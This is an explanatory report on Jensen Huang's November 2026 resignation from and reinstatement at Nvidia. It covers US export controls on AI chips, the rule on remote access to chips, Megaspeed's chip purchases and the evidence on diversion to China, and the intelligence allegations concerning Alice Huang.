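# Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia and his reinstatement, November 2026

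## Nvidia, its chips and US export rules before October 2026

The US chipmaker Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang, who co-founded it in 1993, had resigned as president, chief executive and director. The board had accepted his resignation the day before, according to a filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). The New York Times had reported that US intelligence agencies believed a woman close to him was feeding information to Beijing. China denied trying to ensnare him, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate* (2026). Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November. President Donald Trump said the same day that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated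 at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). A committee of independent directors is still investigating, and government inquiries remain open.

### AI chips and Nvidia's position

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers called parameters. To train a model, engineers repeatedly multiply data by the parameters, measure the error in the output and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce it. Running the finished model takes the same kind of multiplication but no adjustment. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel does them far faster than an ordinary processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games, are built this way. An AI chip is a processor, usually a GPU, that companies use to train and run models.

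Buyers of AI chips pay for fast memory and fast links between chips as well as fast arithmetic. A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory, which is often the bottleneck when the model is answering questions. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so many chips have to exchange results over the links. US officials later wrote their export rules around these three speeds.

Nvidia's hold on the market owes as much to software as to hardware. Programmers use its chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and two decades of AI code is written for it. A laboratory that switches to a rival chip has to rewrite and retune part of that code before it can tell how good the chip is. Thoelcke, in *What Happens to Nvidia If Jensen Huang Steps Down?*, calls developers' attachment to CUDA the company's moat. Nvidia also commits money to its suppliers far ahead of sales. These commitments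 had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A competitor with a good design still has to find factories to make it. In the quarter that Nvidia reported on 17 November, revenue was $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres.

Huang had run the company for all of its 33 years. In January, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) described him as the longest-serving chief executive in Silicon Valley. He held roughly 3.5% of the shares, worth about $180 billion at the $5.1 trillion market value Thoelcke gave in May. He had led the move from games into AI, won developers over to CUDA in person and dealt with heads of state who wanted chips for national projects. Nvidia had capable deputies, but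 Thoelcke found no formal succession plan in its public filings. When Huang resigned, Nvidia temporarily put its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, in charge and began searching for a successor.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rule on AI chips for China. It required exporters to get a licence to send China the most advanced chips, those that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's best products of the time, the A100 and H100. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, near copies with slower links.

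BIS responded a year later, in October 2023, with a rule that dropped link speed from the test and assessed chips mainly by processing performance, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes as specially designed to meet US export limits. It had fast memory but weak processing performance.

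From November 2023, a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, also needed a licence for advanced chips even if it took delivery outside China. The same applied to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo. Without this rule, a Chinese firm could have avoided the controls by opening an office abroad.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into licensing tiers and placed controls on the parameters of certain advanced models. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues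 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that left companies unsure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. Nusca (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO blasts Trump policy, then praises Trump’s vision* that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and expected to lose $10.5 billion of revenue in the first half of the year. Three months after the halt, the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume.

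Huang kept lobbying, and in January 2026 he won Trump's approval to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The legal change appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. Until then, BIS had refused applications unless there was strong reason to grant them, a policy known as a presumption of denial. It would now judge each application for the H200 or a weaker chip on its merits.

The rule set two limits. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. On Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The second limit was a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second, which the H200 also stays under. The H20, which Huang had been selling, has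 a TPP near 2,400, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation that American customers were buying, reaches about 36,000. The H200 he won permission to sell therefore had more than six times the arithmetic power of the H20 and less than half that of the B200.

To get permission, the exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what US customers had received. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its customers so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

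Although export applications were open, Nvidia left Chinese data-centre computing out of its revenue forecast early in 2026, and in November it again assumed no such revenue for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

The rules in force in October 2026 treated a Chinese-headquartered company differently according to what it wanted and where:

| What the company wanted | Rule in October 2026 |
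|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips, delivered to China | Needs a licence; BIS presumes refusal |
| H200 or weaker, shipped from the US to China | Needs a licence; BIS decides case by case |
| Advanced chips, delivered to a subsidiary in a third country | Needs a licence; BIS presumes refusal |
| Computing time on another company's chips in a third country | No general licence requirement |

### Shipping a chip and renting one

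A company in China can train a model without owning any chips. Its engineers log in to a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, upload their data, run the training there and download the finished parameters. Under the rules of October 2026, this was generally lawful as long as the data centre had obtained its chips lawfully, but sending the same chips to the company in China without a licence was an offence.

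The gap came from BIS's long-standing interpretation of the word "export". In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud services fell outside the export regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Those opinions predate the training of large language models. In 2009, a foreign customer renting server time was much less of a concern than a foreign army acquiring a supercomputer.

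Renting out chips leaves the United States with more control than selling them. A data centre operator can find out who is paying and cut a customer off, whereas a chip in Shenzhen is permanently beyond US control. But a model trained on rented chips is no worse than one trained on chips the company owns, so the location of the hardware matters little to anyone worried about the model.

BIS narrowed the gap only after Huang had resigned. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went on public display on 16 November and took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Smaller rentals still need no licence, nor do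 the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

The legality of the earlier rentals is in some dispute. Wiley Rein interprets US controls as not having barred them. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments "significant but contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions favour the operators, at least where nobody had lied about who would own the chips.

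### Diversion through a third country

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a destination or user that the export rules do not allow. It usually relies on a country to which chips can be shipped freely. Until November 2026, BIS enforced no licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's best chips to companies in Singapore or Malaysia that had no Chinese parent, so the seller's checks on the buyer were the main safeguard.

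In the route that came to light in May 2026, a Chinese AI company's subsidiary in Malaysia orders servers with Blackwell chips. The paperwork shows a Malaysian buyer and address, but the sale still needs a licence because the parent company is Chinese. If the seller does not check the ownership, or believes that the government has stopped enforcing the requirement, the chips arrive without a licence. The parent can then use them over a network while they stay in Malaysia, even though the rules exclude it as a user. Or someone can fly them on to China, which breaks the rules a second time.

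Reuters, as relayed by Quartz (2026), raised the question of whether Chinese companies had bought chips through such subsidiaries without licences. On 31 May BIS published guidance stating that the ownership requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. A spokesperson told reporters that the bureau was only clarifying a requirement in place since 2023. The law firm Greenberg Traurig likewise writes in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never suspended the older requirement. Sellers may have understood it differently. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* put the period of doubt at almost a year and called the number of chips exported in that time unclear, while Tom's Hardware relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands, which no official count supports.

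The guidance also meant that, "until further notice", data centres did not have to stop using chips that had already arrived without a valid licence, as the law firm Hogan Lovells told its clients.

The November rule required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said posed an unacceptable risk of diversion. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States were exempt if the exporter reported the transaction. Megaspeed, the data-centre company at the centre of the allegations around Huang, is based in Singapore. It has said there is no evidence that it shipped chips to China.

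### The dispute over sales to China

Huang spoke up for open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run). He also argued that the controls were hurting the United States, which they were meant to protect. In May 2025, just after the halt on the H20, he told investors that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips. "That assumption was always questionable, and now it's clearly wrong," he said. He argued that if Chinese engineers could not buy American chips, they would build on Chinese ones, and the controls would "drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals".

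The argument is strong mainly because of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Developers who write for CUDA keep buying Nvidia's chips and add to the software that makes those chips worth buying. If they have to leave it, they will improve a competitor's platform instead, and may later sell the result to the rest of the world. Huang had billions of dollars at stake, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not refute it. The argument is weakest on quantity. China can make AI chips, but it may not be able to make enough of them, or good enough ones, to replace those the controls keep out. If it cannot, each chip Nvidia sells there adds to China's computing power in the meantime.

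Supporters of tighter rules argued from how the computing power could be used. BIS's text of November 2026 lists the uses of advanced models that the bureau fears: better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, along with cyber-espionage, sabotage of networks and disinformation. BIS presents these as possible dangers and cites no documented cases. The same chip can serve civilian or military purposes, and once it is in China no American official can check what it runs, so supporters of tighter rules thought it sensible to limit the total supply.

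Some critics were more concerned about enforcement of the rules than about their wording. Tom's Hardware reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the May 2026 guidance was needed because BIS had failed to enforce its existing controls. He also said the guidance did not make clear whether BIS was enforcing the checks that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, has to make on orders for AI chips. If it was not, a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary might have its own chips made at TSMC instead of buying Nvidia's.

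The H200 decision gave each camp part of what it wanted. It let Nvidia offer Chinese buyers a competitive product again, as Huang wanted, and its limits on volume and factory capacity addressed the complaint that chips sold to China are unavailable to American companies. When a Chinese laboratory rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Nvidia has still sold the hardware and the laboratory keeps writing software for CUDA. This gives Huang most of what he asked for without any shipments to China, but it also gives the laboratory the computing power that the other camp wanted to deny it.

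## Megaspeed's purchases and where the chips went

Megaspeed International buys servers built around Nvidia chips, installs them in rented data centres, mostly in Malaysia, and sells time on them to customers who run AI models remotely. Its best-documented customer is Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Renting to Chinese customers this way was generally lawful, so the allegations against Megaspeed concern whether it was really a Chinese company that needed a licence for its own chips, and whether it sent any of them on to China.

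### From games company to Nvidia partner

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese video game developer that also sold cloud computing. It took its present name in March 2023, five months after the first US controls on AI chips. Scribner (2026), in *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal*, reconstructs the change from documents compiled by Tesari AI, a national security start-up. Alice Huang became managing director, and her company, Huang Le Limited, became its sole owner. In November 2023, Swiftdata bought Megaspeed, and she and another director soon resigned.

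The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported, citing corporate documents, that Megaspeed's later owner was a shell company belonging to James Tan, a Singaporean based in Shanghai. The shell company's address led the reporters to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. Tan later signed Megaspeed's statement of 12 November 2026 as chairman and chief executive, under his full name, Tan Yong Pong.

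7Road's links to the Chinese state are better documented. The New York Times found that its owners include the central government and several local governments, and Alice Huang had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in it. She also sold 7Road a cloud business in 2019, according to Scribner. *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), a press release from Senator Tom Cotton's office, calls 7Road "Chinese government-owned", which is a stronger claim than that governments are among its shareholders. Under the export rules, a buyer's current parent and headquarters matter, and 7Road had given up its stake. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined Megaspeed's ownership and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

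The evidence about where Megaspeed had its headquarters is less favorable to the company. A human resources manager in the Singapore office told The New York Times that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited, and that most of the clients were Chinese. If the people who ran Megaspeed worked in China, its registration in Singapore might not have been enough to make it a Singaporean buyer.

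Alice Huang's position is also in dispute. On paper, she resigned as managing director in late 2023. Yet US and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept leading the business after resigning. One told Culper Research, a firm that bets against the shares of companies it investigates, that she was "actually still our boss". Culper had a financial interest in the answer, but its account agrees with that of the Justice Department, which had none. Megaspeed says that she left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now, according to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report.

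Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in 2023, the year it split from 7Road. Nvidia's compliance staff had reviewed the company and concluded that its owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. A person close to the compliance department told The New York Times that Nvidia saw Megaspeed as a newcomer that would compete with American cloud companies, and Nvidia officials said it had raised no red flags. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, saw "many red flags", including the ownership claims and possible ties to companies under US sanctions. By late October 2026, Megaspeed had disappeared from Nvidia's list of preferred partners, according to *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims* (Mills, 2026).

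Most of the hardware went to Speedmatrix, a subsidiary Megaspeed set up in Malaysia in early 2024. Other affiliates are in Indonesia and Thailand. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and three other affiliates on the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods. It also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had taken place. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted controlled chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its reputation.

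### From $2 billion to $13.3 billion

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through server makers and distributors, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. Megaspeed's largest known supplier was Aivres Systems, a server maker in California. Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Nvidia needs a special licence to sell to Inspur, but Aivres can buy its chips freely because it records its sales as an American company, legal experts told The New York Times. Neither Inspur nor Aivres answered the newspaper's questions.

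Journalists have put four different totals on Megaspeed's dealings, using three kinds of record:

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Restricted Nvidia equipment shipped to Speedmatrix | June 2024 to June 2025 | Import records from ImportGenius, a trade-data company |
| $4.6 billion | About 136,000 Nvidia chips imported by Megaspeed | 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs data |
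| $4.8 billion | AI equipment containing Nvidia chips, acquired by Speedmatrix | June 2024 to February 2026 | Import records from ImportGenius |
| $13.3 billion | Orders, deposits, leases, loans and amendments, some of them overlapping | 2024 and 2025 | 110 internal contract approvals |

The New York Times published the first and lowest figure in October 2025. It counted more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix, which received about $1 billion worth of equipment in its first three months and roughly another $1 billion over the next nine. One shipment, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024, held $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips, which Nvidia had originally made for China.

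Bloomberg then published the $4.6 billion figure, which averages about $34,000 for each of the 136,000 chips. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell generation, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site that relayed the findings. The average is believable because an H200 server, which normally holds eight chips, cost about $243,000 in Megaspeed's internal records, or about $30,000 a chip, and Blackwell chips cost more.

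The $4.8 billion figure is harder to reconcile with the first, because both come from ImportGenius and concern Speedmatrix. Either Speedmatrix received about $2.8 billion of equipment in the eight months after June 2025, or the first count missed a lot. Mills attributes the increase to further examination of the import records, which supports the second explanation, as does The New York Times' finding that shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025. But the records behind the larger total run to February 2026, so some equipment evidently arrived later. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, so anything that arrived after that probably came from an intermediary that already had stock or was not covered by Nvidia's ban.

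Reuters obtained the records behind the $13.3 billion total, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) breaks it down. This total is a much poorer measure of purchases than the other three. The largest orders from Aivres add up to about $2.5 billion. Most of the rest is Alibaba's deposits and computing contracts, data centre leases, and dealings between Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went through.

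The total also seems to count some machines twice. Megaspeed ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres for $547 million, and a separate $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules". In July 2025 Megaspeed ordered 249 modules with Blackwell chips for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each, roughly the price of a full 72-chip rack. A $1.1 billion agreement with Apex then added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of 249 racks, the speed that Nvidia's specifications imply for a 72-chip Blackwell rack working on 16-bit numbers. Megaspeed was almost certainly buying these machines to rent them to Alibaba, and the total includes both the purchases and the rentals.

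The best estimate of the hardware's value remains the $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion in the customs and import records. The $13.3 billion should not be added to it.

### Alibaba's money

In October 2025, The New York Times could not determine where Megaspeed got billions of dollars to buy chips. According to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press, the company had no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024, while its total assets grew about ninetyfold in a year to almost $3 billion.

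Alibaba may have provided part of the money. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex, $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million a unit, slightly more than Megaspeed agreed to pay Aivres for each Blackwell module that summer, and would cover nearly the whole cost of the hardware. Both entries amend the same contract, which runs to March 2028, so one may partly replace the other, and adding the two sums could overstate the total. If Apex paid even one of the deposits, Alibaba was financing the machines as well as renting them. The deposits came too late to explain the 2024 assets.

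Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that financing a supplier's hardware did not make the arrangement unlawful, since the customer still rents the chips and does not buy them. The size of the contracts helps explain why BIS restricted large rentals in November 2026. The single $1.1 billion agreement covered 44,820 petaflops, which is about sixty times the new licensing threshold if Megaspeed measured them on 16-bit numbers.

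These contracts also suggest that many of the chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia to provide computing power for Alibaba. The internal records do not identify the final users, so they cannot confirm this, and Reuters found nothing in them to show that hardware had reached China.

### Boxes, missing chips and empty offices

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor, Malaysia, because of suspicions about how much the company was buying. Much of the Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. Three people familiar with the inspection described it to The New York Times and said officials suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence.

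Sealed boxes are suspicious because a smuggler can show them to an inspector and ship them out afterwards, and uninstalled equipment is easier to move. But Mills goes too far in writing that they "pointed toward transshipment", meaning shipment onward to another country. The first big deliveries had arrived only at the end of June, and a billion dollars of servers followed within three months, so a new company could easily fall behind in unpacking them. The officials would have learned much more from a second visit some months later, to see whether the same boxes were still there or the same servers were running.

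Bloomberg's comparison of imports with installed chips is better evidence because it covers all of Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Even 20,000 missing chips would be about 15% of the 136,000 imported. The research group Epoch AI cites the finding in its work on chip smuggling but writes that Bloomberg "insinuates" the shortfall, which suggests that Epoch did not consider it proved.

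The missing chips could have been in storage, or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Storage is plausible partly because Megaspeed may not have had enough electricity to run them all. According to Nvidia's specifications, an eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts and a 72-chip Blackwell rack more than 130, so running 136,000 chips, half of them Blackwell, would take around 200 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed was still looking for power on that scale in 2025. In May it recorded an agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts over seven years, and in August a proposed deal for another 100 megawatts that the supplier would deliver only during 2026. The chips may have arrived before there was enough power to run them. However, leaving Blackwell chips idle in a warehouse would be expensive, and storing them there would also suit a smuggler.

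The chips have since become harder to trace. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, ended its contract with Megaspeed at a Malaysian site after the US inquiry began, and gave the 68.4 megawatts reserved there to another cloud company, Zenplayer. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* concluded that Megaspeed "essentially ceases to exist". The contracts that Reuters found suggest that this conclusion was premature, but any servers at the site would have had to be moved.

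The empty offices are the weakest evidence of diversion, because a cloud company's work happens at data centres that other firms run, and it needs few office staff. New York Times reporters found two employees at Megaspeed's office in Singapore's business district. The address on Speedmatrix's shipping records was a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign above it. Speedmatrix also had an office in a Johor shopping mall, with reflective windows and fingerprint locks, where an administrator said of the company's business, "It's not clear." The visits are better evidence about the location of Megaspeed's real headquarters, since they make it harder to believe that anyone ran a multibillion-dollar business from Singapore.

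### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

The most concrete evidence that Blackwell chips reached China through people close to Megaspeed emerged after Jensen Huang had returned to his post. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed the chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and that the lender's filings from that month gave the rack's serial number. It also reports that Shanghai Kezhan described a server with GB200 chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

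Bloomberg traced the Blackwell rack pledged as collateral to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. The borrower could have misdescribed the rack, but its serial number can be checked. Trump has said that he does not want Blackwell chips going to China. Huang had once argued that such systems, which are about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle, but if the filing is accurate, one reached Shanghai.

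The connection to Megaspeed's own purchases is much weaker. Megaspeed placed its largest known orders with Aivres, and no published record shows that it had the Gigabyte rack. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The identified equipment is one rack and one server, which could account for hardly any of the tens of thousands of chips that Bloomberg could not locate.

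New York Times reporters separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to Alice Huang, as Stanciuc mentions. At eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips. But Huang had business interests besides Megaspeed. An investigator would have to match the servers to the shipments Speedmatrix received in order to count their chips as diverted by Megaspeed.

### DeepSeek and other smuggling cases

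In December 2025, the technology news site The Information made a more detailed allegation of smuggling, this time about DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up known for its open-weight models. Bloomberg relayed it on 10 December in *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). According to unnamed sources, DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips that had been smuggled into China. The sources said smugglers first installed the chips in data centres in countries that allowed their sale. After companies that develop server equipment had inspected the installations, the smugglers dismantled them and shipped the chips to China.

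The Information's account alleges hardware smuggling, which is separate from the remote access that Alibaba bought. US officials feared the same trick when they saw the boxes at Sedenak, but in this account chips could be removed even after the servers were installed and running. The Information did not specify the countries, so the account cannot be matched to Megaspeed's data centres.

Other cases show that Nvidia chips are smuggled. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors have alleged far larger schemes, including one in which employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. A June 2026 letter to Nvidia released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026)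 contrasted such prosecutions with Huang's public claim that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. These cases make it more plausible that a company in Megaspeed's position could move chips on a large scale, but they are not evidence that Megaspeed did so.

### The replies of Nvidia and Megaspeed

In October 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, most recently that week, and "found no evidence of diversion". He said Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud" of a kind the export rules allowed. Nvidia responded to Bloomberg's figures in much the same way, according to Crypto News Navigator.

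This assurance looks weaker now than it did at the time. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. When the newspaper asked about the missing orders, Nvidia confirmed that there had been none for months but gave no reason. The statement may still have been true, since Nvidia could have cut Megaspeed off as a precaution without having found wrongdoing. But readers would have judged it differently if they had known about the "no sell" list. "Small" is also an odd description of a business that had imported more than 100,000 chips, unless Nvidia was describing only what its staff had seen running. In that case, Nvidia's own inspections support Bloomberg's finding that many of the chips were somewhere else.

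Megaspeed has denied the allegations throughout. In October 2025 it said it complied fully with US export controls, and in December it said there was "no evidence" it had shipped advanced chips to China. Its statement of 12 November 2026, the first since the scandal over Huang broke, was more conciliatory. The company said it took the controls "extremely seriously", had already cooperated with BIS and would cooperate with any other US authority. Three days later it again denied breaking the law and said outside lawyers were carrying out an internal investigation.

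In its November statement, Megaspeed also said it had hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Customs records show roughly how many it imported, and Nvidia's hardware carries serial numbers, so a full list with locations would show how many chips are missing and which ones. Investigators could then look for the missing serial numbers in places such as the Shanghai loan filings. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, they would need to check the machines in person. A total without serial numbers would add little to what Bloomberg found about the shortfall.

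## What US officials suspected before the story became public

By the autumn of 2025, two suspicions about Megaspeed had reached senior US officials. Export investigators at the Commerce Department thought the company might be diverting Nvidia chips to China. Intelligence officials believed that Alice Huang, who had run the company, was a Chinese agent and had grown close to Jensen Huang. The government has since publicly confirmed the export inquiry. Nearly everything known about the intelligence comes from unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times and a few other news organisations.

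| When | What reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Official statement |
| May–June 2025 | Investigators request Nvidia's sales records, inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators | Unnamed officials |
| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the case | Official statement, without a date |
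| October 2025 | Officials brief President Trump about the relationship | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | A classified memo circulates, and Marco Rubio warns Trump on the way to China | Unnamed sources; Trump denies hearing of it then |

### The Commerce inquiry and its transfer

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry after its monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement it issued with the Justice Department on 17 November 2026. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of the company's sales to Megaspeed, direct and through intermediaries. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The request probably prompted the ban, since Nvidia officials said their own review of Megaspeed had raised no red flags.

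Also in June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officers to carry out an end-use check, which establishes whether exported goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as agreed. They interviewed Alice Huang during the visit. It is unclear whether the agents knew that anyone suspected her of spying. If she was working for Chinese intelligence, the interview alerted her handlers to the inquiry four months before officials reportedly told the president about her.

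In August, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays The New York Times' account of the exchange. Teter wrote that the agents' boss, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to continue to follow procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact had breached procedure and could taint the case.

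Company lawyers often talk to investigators, and Nvidia had records that Commerce needed. Citing the head of the bureau was riskier because agents might take it as a hint about what he wanted, and a defence lawyer could later argue that politics had shaped the investigation.

It is unclear whether Kessler gave permission. The claim that he did comes from Teter's email, and the account of Kessler's reply comes from an anonymous Commerce official. A Commerce spokesperson said that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, a dated log of the allegations and replies. The spokesperson's statement is compatible both with Kessler having told Nvidia it could write and with Teter having overstated what Kessler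 told him.

The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. There is little evidence that Nvidia's lawyer got the investigation stopped, though Stanciuc's title could give that impression. The agents refused the meeting, and the case went to the only department that can bring criminal charges. BIS can fine companies and restrict their purchases, but a serious smuggling case normally ends up with federal prosecutors. Worry about a tainted inquiry may have sped up the move, or Justice may have wanted the case once the agents had inspected the company.

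In their joint statement, the two departments said that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. They gave no date and did not mention Teter's emails. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not identify the reports, so the statement cannot count as a denial of the August exchange.

A stronger argument is that the transfer slowed things down. Public Trust Tracker records that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". More than a year later, prosecutors had announced no charges over Megaspeed, and BIS did not restrict the company's purchases until November 2026. Fear of alerting a suspect, which often leads investigators to put off public measures, was a weak reason for delay here because agents had already inspected Megaspeed and questioned the woman they believed was running it.

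### The intelligence assessment

US intelligence officials concluded that Alice Huang was working for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) says US officials also claim that she and Jensen Huang were romantically involved. The ministry reportedly wanted her to gather information about him and influence his views on selling AI chips to Chinese companies. China denies the allegations.

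It would be hard to tell whether she achieved the second aim. Jensen Huang had billions of dollars of sales at stake and would have lobbied against the controls without encouragement from Beijing, so his lobbying is not evidence that an agent had influenced him. The first aim makes more sense. Huang spoke regularly with Trump about export policy, and Beijing would have found it useful to know in advance what either man intended, even if Huang never mentioned a chip design.

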